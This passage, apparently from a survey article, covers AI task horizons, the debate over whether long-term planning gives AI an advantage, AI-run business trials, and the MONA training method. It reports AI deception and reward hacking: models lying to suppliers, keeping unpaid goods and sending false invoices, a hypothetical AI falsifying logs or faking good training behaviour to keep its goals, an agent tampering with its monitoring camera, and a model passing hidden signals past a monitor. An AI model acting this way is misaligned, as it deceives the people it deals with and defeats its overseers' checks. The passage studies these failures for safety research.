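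"About a working week" is a rough figure. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 times the lower end, because the model could do most of METR's tasks. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

### Length and economic value

Agents that can do longer tasks are likely to be more useful because people have to instruct them less often. Someone who delegates an eight-hour day of work in ten-minute pieces has to write instructions and check results 48 times. An agent that can do the whole day's work needs instructions only once.

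Delegating a task to an AI agent saves less time when the result is harder to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to start again after a failure, delegating saves pT − c hours on average. For an eight-hour task with p = 0.5, the average saving is 3 hours if checking takes one hour and zero if it takes four.

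A researcher at METR who helped create the measure also argues that some tasks aren't worth automating until the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. The researcher adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, since an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

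There is little direct evidence that economic value rises with task length, and some of it doesn't fit the idea well. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs with known prices. The same researcher notes that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with how often a model succeeded at it. He says he doesn't know why. Prices may be a poor guide to hours, or longer jobs may not have been harder for the model. Either way, a longer horizon would not have predicted which jobs the model could earn money from.

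Tests on ordinary work also give lower results than the trend might suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, so the conversion could account for part of the gap.

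A horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor estimate of how much paid work an agent can do, though longer tasks may still have value. Businesses run by AI are a more direct test, since their profits depend on many decisions made over months.

### Long tasks made of reliable short steps

METR's measure records only whether an agent finishes a task, not how far ahead it plans. An agent can finish a long task by taking one sensible short step after another, as long as it seldom makes a mistake it can't repair.

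If every step has to succeed, the arithmetic is the same as for a chain of independent predictions. The table shows how many steps the agent has a 50% or 80% chance of completing. The last column converts the 50% figure into human time, assuming each step would take a person five minutes.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% | Steps at 80% | Human time at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | about half an hour |
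| 99% | 69 | 22 | about 6 hours |
| 99.9% | about 690 | about 220 | about 58 hours |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 | about 2,200 | about 580 hours |

When an agent's error rate falls from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, the tasks it can complete grow from less than a day's work to more than a week's, even though it plans no further ahead than before.

Experiments on carrying out long tasks support this distinction. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models both the knowledge and the plan that a task required, so they only had to carry it out. Models that answered without reasoning in writing made more mistakes per step once they had already made some. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at its hundredth turn. Since the models didn't have to make the plan, better foresight can't explain the difference.

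*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons partly to greater reliability, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. In METR's example of a typical long task, an agent debugs a complicated system, and each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The agent needs a good memory of the last few hours, but it can test each fix immediately instead of forecasting its effects.

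Foresight may still help agents complete long tasks. Early in a software project, the right step can depend on what the program will have to do later, and looking ahead has helped language models in some multi-step tasks. A single score for finishing the task doesn't show whether an agent foresaw a problem or ran into it and recovered.

### Whether the risk of failure is constant

The step table assumes that the risk of failure is the same at every step. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data fitted a similar assumption well, namely that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

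If the risk of failure stayed constant during a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, as in the table, but METR's 2025 figure was about a fifth. Later analyses fitted more flexible curves, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. This might be because agents settle into a task or learn from early mistakes.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at 0.1% of steps in half of all tasks and at 5% of steps in the other half. It completes 79% of ten-step tasks. If all tasks were equally risky, it would complete 10% of 100-step tasks, but it completes 46%, because it still finishes most of the easy ones. The risk per step seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant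 within every task.

Repeated runs help distinguish these explanations. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Its failures therefore depended much more on which task it faced than on occasional random slips. Some tasks probably required something it lacked, perhaps a technical skill, a piece of knowledge or the ability to look ahead.

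Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder because it belongs to a longer task. In four experiments, he asked two open models for either a given number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The largest single cause seems to have been the longer lists in the prompt, which the models had to consult as they worked. An agent can therefore do worse on a long task because it has more material to keep track of, even if no step requires it to think about the future.

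### Tasks without quick, clear feedback

Most of METR's earlier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than 8. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

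The November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

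One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately. Developers find this kind of training harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. The developers of the imaginary forecaster Requiem had the same problem with its longer forecasts.

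Quick feedback also reduces the need for foresight during the task. A programmer who can run a test every minute can try an idea and drop it if it fails. Someone designing an evaluation has to predict, before building it, whether researchers will learn something useful from running it on several models. If agents are weak at this kind of prediction, their long time horizons on software tasks will overstate how well they plan when results arrive months later.

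The two judgement tasks are only suggestive evidence that distant consequences make choices harder for models, because neither task varied how long the results took to arrive. Scoring an argument involves no delay, and a model could fail at it because it has poor standards for arguments. *The Tasteful Agent* is better evidence because it compared choices with nearer and more distant consequences.

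### Criticisms and METR's replies

The most serious weakness has been the shortage of very long tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Experts estimated the rest. Across the whole set, 29% of the human times were estimates.

The measured times are biased in both directions. METR pays people a bonus for speed and counts only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter. But these people are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

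METR mainly replies that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. If every human completion time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. The researcher at METR adds that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length should make little difference to the long-run trend. He is less confident about recent growth because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If the tasks that supposedly take a week really took half a week, the rise in horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 4.3 doublings over 19 months instead of 5.3, and the doubling time would be about 4.4 months instead of 3.6.

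Two recent reanalyses support much of this reply. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR has said that it left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and has acknowledged that including them would increase task lengths. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

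In the reanalysis published in October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined whether longer tasks are always harder. They found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their corrections mostly affect older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and they do not dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that difficulty could level off or jump again among tasks longer than those METR had, and that METR's usual method would not detect this.

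Predictions of future horizons are less certain than the past trend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. All four matched that data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models at the time were poor at interpreting images.

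The idea of a very long task may stop being meaningful, because long projects can be divided. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but companies routinely split projects that take months. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large project while others carry out the pieces, so no single agent would need to work on it from start to finish. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

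## The argument that long-term planning gives AI little advantage

If people can run a large project and hand the pieces to AI, an AI that plans the whole project may add little. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made this case in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to overtake people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but to have a much smaller advantage, if any, at long-range strategies too elaborate for people to follow, which they call "three-dimensional chess".

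### The hypothesis in dispute

The essay responds to the fear that people will lose control to AI. Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a successful AI with long-term goals. They doubt a stronger hypothesis, that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If this hypothesis is false, people could defend themselves against a hostile AI with powerful short-term AIs, for example by using them to find security holes and help close them.

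In the essay, a goal is long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a plot to take over the world, in time, complexity and the number of people involved. Raising a company's market value over the next decade qualifies, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence before carrying it out. Winning a chess game or designing a bridge doesn't, because people can check the result soon or test the design before they build it. A chess program therefore has a short-term goal even if it searches many moves ahead. The distinction depends largely on how soon and how reliably someone can evaluate the work, which is different from how far ahead the system plans.

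Some critics doubted that losing control of AI requires the stronger hypothesis, since an AI with ordinary human skill at strategy and superhuman skill at hacking might be dangerous enough. The reply was that such an AI would be one more dangerous actor in a world that already has some, and that its opponents would have the same hacking tools. This reply assumes that those opponents can trust their own AIs.

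The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that planning is useful enough for developers to want it. He singled out the abilities to make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and to understand what a system could gain from having power over people and resources. Many tasks that people want done seem to require these abilities or to go much better with them. Carlsmith also doubted part of this case, because a task that people do by planning may not require an AI to plan. Model-free learners, which act well without consulting a model, are one reason to share his doubt.

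Carlsmith's argument requires long-term planning to give a smaller advantage than the hypothesis that Barak and Edelman dispute does. A company will build a planner that earns 10% more than the alternative, even if everyone without one can still compete. The cost of banning long-term planning also depends on this smaller advantage.

### Diminishing returns at long range

Barak and Edelman argue mainly that skill at processing information helps less as the horizon grows. They expect forecasting error to rise with the horizon until it matches the error of some simple rule, such as predicting average weather for the season. Beyond that point, a highly skilled forecaster does no better than a mediocre one who knows the rule. Skill helps most at middle distances, where the answer is neither obvious nor unknowable.

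The regular doubling of forecast errors in chaotic systems supports this argument, but not every subject behaves that way. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, experts on nuclear weapons still did much better than the base rate after 25 years. On some questions, skill may therefore still improve forecasts made decades ahead.

One critic objected that economic growth and technology are not bounded chaotic systems. Weather stays within a range and eventually loses all trace of where it started. Wealth and technical knowledge have kept growing for centuries without settling into a range, so an early advantage can last and accumulate. For example, a fund growing 5% a year reaches 11.5 times its original size after 50 years, while one growing 6% reaches 18.4 times. The second fund ends up 60% larger without its manager having to forecast anything 50 years ahead.

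The defence of the essay was that such a system has a predictable part and a chaotic part, and that a fairly simple rule, in this example reinvesting the returns, captures the predictable part. This limits the value of elaborate strategies but not of caring about the future, because a manager who counted only this year's spending would never reinvest. The defence also leaves open where the extra 1% comes from. If it comes from better engineering, people with short-term AI could earn it too.

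The claim about diminishing returns is strongest when applied to forecasting. An AI that forecasts slightly better than people may gain little from that advantage at very long range, but it could still do much better than a myopic system by saving, investing and keeping its options open.

### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also look for diminishing returns among people, using an earlier study of Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The third column gives the distance from the average man in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

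| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
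| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

According to the essay, AI's main advantage over people will be processing a lot of information quickly, a skill that such tests roughly measure in people. If that skill were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But leaders score lower than doctors, even though most leaders earn more and make decisions with more distant consequences.

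The test scores of chief executives are the weakest evidence in the essay. The army's scale stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above average, so no group could have averaged three standard deviations above. Chief executives' scores also rise steadily with company size, and those who run the largest firms score about as high as lawyers and judges. This pattern fits the view that ability matters more in bigger jobs at least as well as it fits the essay's argument.

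The averages would also be modest if companies looked for several qualities at once. Suppose success as a chief executive depended equally on 16 unrelated qualities, of which the test measured one, and companies hired the best person in every thousand. Their chief executives would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the figure for large Swedish firms. Yet in this example a higher score always improves performance, and the benefit never diminishes.

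Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, given how much companies already pay them. But their data could show at most how much ability matters within the human range, and an AI's ability might be far outside it.

### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

The essay compares two ways of using AI to run a company. In the first, a human chief executive takes advice from an AI, which simulates the effects of possible decisions and explains its suggestions in terms people can check. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, the AI is the chief executive and follows a strategy that it can't explain briefly, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen based on a vast tree of moves and replies. The benefits come only if the company keeps following the strategy, so the owners have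 to trust the AI blindly.

Barak and Edelman think an AI adviser is plausible, but they see little or no evidence that handing control to an AI whose reasons nobody could follow would bring benefits. Searching many moves ahead works in chess because the rules are fixed and the whole position is visible, and neither is true of company strategy. They also doubt that sensible boards would hand over control in this way, when boards already disagree about how well human executives have done.

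The comparison leaves out an AI that plans far ahead and can explain itself. A good adviser also needs long-range foresight, because to recommend selling at a loss it has to predict what the extra market share will be worth years later. The human keeps the right to decide, but the company still depends on the AI's forecasts. If the adviser is nearly always right, the human may approve whatever it suggests, which leaves little difference between the two arrangements.

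Customers, regulators and investors may still prefer to deal with a company run by a person, because they trust people more, even if an AI would make slightly better decisions. Critics replied that an AI could use a willing person as its public face.

### Short-term parts from long-term systems

Barak and Edelman also claim that developers may be able to extract short-term parts from a powerful system with long-term goals, and that these parts could be just as useful as the full system. They cite researchers who found useful internal representations in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Some of AlphaZero's components also inspired improvements to the chess engine Stockfish, which later beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. They add that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so even a complex system could justify its proposals to a simpler checker.

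Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that extraction looks extremely difficult and that nobody knows how to do it even in principle. The chess example is weak evidence that it can be done, because winning a chess game is a short-term goal by the essay's own definition, so AlphaZero was not a long-term system. Stockfish also searches many moves ahead, so borrowing from AlphaZero did not remove the planning.

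### Training signals that weaken with the horizon

The essay's fourth claim is that a reinforcement learning system has little to learn from when the only reward comes at the end of a long sequence and any step can lead to a dead end, because it seldom reaches the reward. The chance of reaching it is (1 − e)ᴴ, where e is the chance of a dead end at each step and H is the number of steps.

| Steps before the reward | 5% chance of a dead end per step | 1% | 0.1% |
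|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

Reinforcement learning has become more successful since 2022, when Barak and Edelman wrote that its success outside games and other simple settings was very limited. Developers have since used it to improve language models at coding and mathematics, and the length of the tasks that the best agents can finish has grown from minutes of human work to about a working week.

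The table suggests why this happened despite the claim. The chance of reaching the reward still falls exponentially, but a model that has learned from a huge amount of text makes fewer fatal mistakes, which puts it in a column further to the right. Developers can also reward progress along the way, for example when a program passes one of its tests. Temporal difference learning lets a system learn from its own later estimates before the final result arrives.

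Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try another move. Software agents can often do the same by restoring a saved copy of their files. Nobody can return a company to where it was three years ago, and a ten-year strategy takes a decade to produce one final result. The claim that long-term planning gives AI little advantage therefore remains plausible for plans lasting years, although it has proved wrong for tasks lasting hours or days.

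### Whether short-term training gives short-term goals

Because long-term training is hard, the essay predicts that developers will train powerful AIs on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. It argues that learning on the job probably wouldn't make much difference. By its figures, a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, so a training run of a trillion tokens equals about 500,000 years of reading. The essay gives 5 million years, which seems to be a mistake.

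Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained this way would reliably develop a long-term goal only if the goal had some lasting connection with the short-term objective. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score, and score well on every later task. But if training rewards each task separately, the AI has no reason to accept the low score. GPT-3 showed the same lack of scheming on a small scale. It could have made its text very predictable by repeating "blah" until the next "blah" was almost certain, but training had rewarded it only for predicting the next word of human writing.

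Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage will probably be greatest in short, well-defined decisions. His main disagreement was that developers could lengthen an AI's planning horizon without wanting a long-term planner. Suppose a company trains an AI programmer on what happens in the first hour after its code goes live, because running code is a better test than reading it. Training then rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides complaints or falsifies the logs. A month later, the company discovers the tampering and trains the AI with these cases marked as failures. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would discover within a month, which requires it to take the whole month into account. Each time the company repeats the correction, it may lengthen the horizon again.

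Christiano made a wild guess of a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. He also described a second route, in which an AI with almost any long-term goal might perform well in training to stop its developers from changing that goal. Good short-term results therefore wouldn't prove that its goals were short-term.

One response was that companies would suffer much of the harm from tampering themselves, as they do when they employ a dishonest accountant, and would deal with it properly. Christiano expected strong pressure to choose a quick fix if a real one was expensive. Even if Barak and Edelman are right that chaos makes distant forecasts inaccurate, his argument that long-term AIs could come to dominate because short-term objectives are too easy to cheat could still hold.

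### A simulated year in business

Since the essay appeared, researchers have begun to test AI at running small businesses. The longest-running series comes from the company Andon Labs. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

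Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result by mid-November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Several of the other scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The first row is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, as given in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Player | Balance after one year | Share of the human estimate |
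|---|---|---|
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The best model earned about a quarter of the $63,000 estimated for a human. Progress has been quick, with Grok 4.3 finishing with $35 and Grok 4.7 with more than $10,000. At September's rate of about $822 a month, the record would take nearly five more years to reach the human estimate. That estimate does not come from a person playing the game, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

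Andon Labs found that the best models tend to keep working at a steady rate all year and to get good prices, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. These are mostly short-term skills applied reliably hundreds of times, so foresight is not obviously what distinguishes the best models. This fits the essay's view of where AI is useful, but it also reflects the game, which has few decisions whose benefits come only after many months.

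According to Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 scored low partly because it treated the business as a test and acted cautiously. 新智元 reports that the model recalled a paper about the benchmark and treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible tricks. It placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. The benchmark may therefore underrate the planning ability of a model that would take more risks in a real shop.

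The simulation also produced a small example of how a measured result can differ from what an owner would want. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Both tactics can raise the final balance, which does not include any damage to the business's reputation after the year ends. Lying was not necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, which beat both models, never lied.

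### Businesses with real money

In Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office from 2025, with help from Andon Labs. In the first phase, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, Claude chose the products, set the prices and managed the stock under the name Claudius. It was good at finding unusual items, such as Dutch specialities. But staff talked it into discounts, including selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, and the shop lost money.

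For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash to set targets and pressure it to perform. Claudius also got better tools, including reminders and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that with these changes and newer models, the shop made a profit and expanded to New York and London. This is the closest real example of an AI chief executive, but so much changed at once that it's unclear whether the manager contributed to the profit. Collecting payment before ordering would have prevented some losses without any long-range strategy.

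Starting a business from scratch has proved harder. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided the invoices. Almost every model chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

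A newer test gave the models more money and stricter rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, three models each invented and ran five real businesses, with names such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 in starting capital and could not send unsolicited messages. All 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models:

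| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales but spent more on advertising than those sales brought in. About 1.7% of clicks on its ads led to purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

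A 77-hour limit favours short-sighted behaviour. The test includes the cost of advertising but not sales to customers who return a month later. Many successful human businesses would also have lost money in their first three days, and no human founders took the same test. The low rate of purchases is better evidence of a weakness than the losses, because it measures how well the models sold things during the test.

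### Plans that last for years

Barak and Edelman proposed comparing a company led by a human with AI advisers to a company run by AI alone, and none of these tests does that. Most of the models worked alone or competed with other models, and Claudius had an AI manager in its second phase. Their poor results show that AI cannot yet replace a competent shopkeeper or founder, but the essay's argument is about future systems that are far better than people at most intellectual work. Even those systems might gain little from long-range strategy, but today's models may be failing because they lack short-term skills that their successors will have.

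The simulated year also requires less long-term planning than its length suggests. A vending machine owner who orders too many drinks finds out within weeks and can order fewer next time. The year consists largely of such short cycles, and a model can do well by handling each one competently. By contrast, a company that builds a factory or develops a drug may have to commit most of its money years before it learns whether the decision was right.

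A more direct test would be to give two copies of the same model the same business, and instruct one to maximise each week's profit and the other to maximise the balance after a year. Comparing the results would show how much the longer horizon helps in that business. Testing a ten-year plan this way would take ten years or require a simulation. A simulation could cover ten years in a few days, but its designers would first have to decide how predictable to make the market, and Barak and Edelman disagree with their critics on that point.

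## Attempts to do without long-term planning, and what they cost

If Barak and Edelman are right that long-term planning gives AI little advantage, AI systems should lose little without it. Three proposals would remove it in different ways. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, takes away a system's incentive to prepare for later rewards. Cohen and colleagues propose forbidding developers from building highly capable long-term planning agents. Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would make predictions without pursuing goals.

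### How MONA changes training

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for both the immediate and later rewards it leads to. A system can therefore learn to give up some reward now for a larger reward later. It can also learn to influence a later evaluation so that it goes well even if the system's work is bad. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the system's designers would not want.

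*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that need several steps working together. Multi-step hacks are harder to detect because each step can look harmless and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It reinforces each action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model. If r is the reward for a step and a is the overseer's approval, the first action is chosen to maximise

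ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + a₁

MONA sets the discount factor to 0, so the system takes account of the future only through the approval.

Suppose a system has to write a checklist for a job and then do the job. An overseer scores the checklist, and a program scores the work against it.

| Checklist | Score for the checklist | Score for the job | Total that ordinary training reinforces (γ = 1) | Score that MONA reinforces | True quality of the job |
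|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Too easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training teaches the system to write the easy checklist, and would at any γ above 0.25. MONA teaches it to write the thorough one, because the score for the job has no effect on how it learns to write checklists. The MONA system gets a lower total score but does the job three times as well.

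MONA can remove the incentive to write an easy checklist even if the overseer doesn't notice that it is too easy. If the overseer scored an easy checklist and a harder one both at 0.9, ordinary training would still favour the easy one, while MONA would give the system no reason to prefer either. But if the overseer scored the easy one higher, MONA would teach the system to write it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A MONA agent can gain by influencing its action's immediate result, reward and approval, but not by influencing anything later. So it can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

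### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same feedback for both. The only difference was whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points.

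The third task was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The agent could earn a second point by interfering with the camera that monitored it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the exact rates for this task from the data the original team released.

| Task | Method | Measured reward | Intended performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Ordinary | Higher | Worse on hidden tests |
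| Programming | MONA | Lower | Better on hidden tests |
| Loans | Ordinary | Close to the maximum of 1 | Decisions depended on nationality |
| Loans | MONA | About 0.4 | About the best possible without nationality |
| Grid | Ordinary | Up to 2 points | Intended behaviour in 7.7% of runs, tampering in 91.5% |
| Grid | MONA | Up to 1 point | Intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs, no tampering |

In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it almost never found one under either training method. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not, so the ordinarily trained model had been passing on the nationality in a form the monitor missed.

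The experiments show that MONA can prevent these hacks, but they provide less evidence about what is lost by using it. The team designed every task so that hacking would be rewarded, which makes ordinary training look bad. The two language tasks had only two steps, and the model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. The team also had to tell the model to program badly, because it was already too good at such problems to improve. In the grid task, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. The 99.9% result therefore shows that MONA can pass an overseer's foresight on to the agent when the overseer has plenty of it.

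Farquhar and colleagues also varied the agent's horizon and the accuracy of the approval in the grid task. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and a long enough horizon brought back the tampering. Designers would therefore have to look for a horizon in between without knowing how many steps a hack takes.

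### Foresight moves to the overseer

In the choice between 3 now and a possible 10 later, a MONA system compares 3 with ten times the overseer's estimate of p. If the true p is 0.6 and the overseer estimates 0.2, the system learns to take the 3 and gets 3 less on average than the second option would yield. An ordinary learner that tried the second option often enough would learn that it yields 6 on average, even if nobody had predicted it. If the true p is 0.1 and the overseer estimates 0.5, the MONA system takes the gamble and gets 2 less on average than if it had taken the 3. A MONA system's long-term choices are therefore only as good as its overseer's forecasts, which, like any forecasts, get less accurate the further ahead they look.

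MONA also loses good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder at first, but later considered it brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty producing it. Winning in Go is exactly defined, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. But when the reward only roughly measures what people want, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and people can't always tell which.

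The overseer doesn't have to be able to devise the plan. Suppose an expert correctly estimates that she would succeed at a task 60% of the time after one action and 70% of the time after another. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will do at least as well as the expert, and it may do better if she would sometimes have chosen the other. Farquhar and colleagues prove this, and also that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval reflects perfect foresight. Both results assume accurate forecasts, which an overseer of a long project is likely to lack.

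An obvious remedy is to let the overseer see how things turn out, but this can bring the hacks back. In one version of the loan experiment, a second model with fixed behaviour made the decision, and its result determined the approval for the rewritten application. The first model soon learned to influence the second, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of judging an action from safest to least safe:

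| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could finish the task from there | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | May reward a hack that the overseer doesn't understand |
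| Finishes the task personally in a simulator or in reality | The agent may learn to steer the overseer |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary training |
| Waits for the agent's real result | Identical to ordinary training |

The foresight available to the agent generally increases down the table as the protection decreases. The main experiments used the second method.

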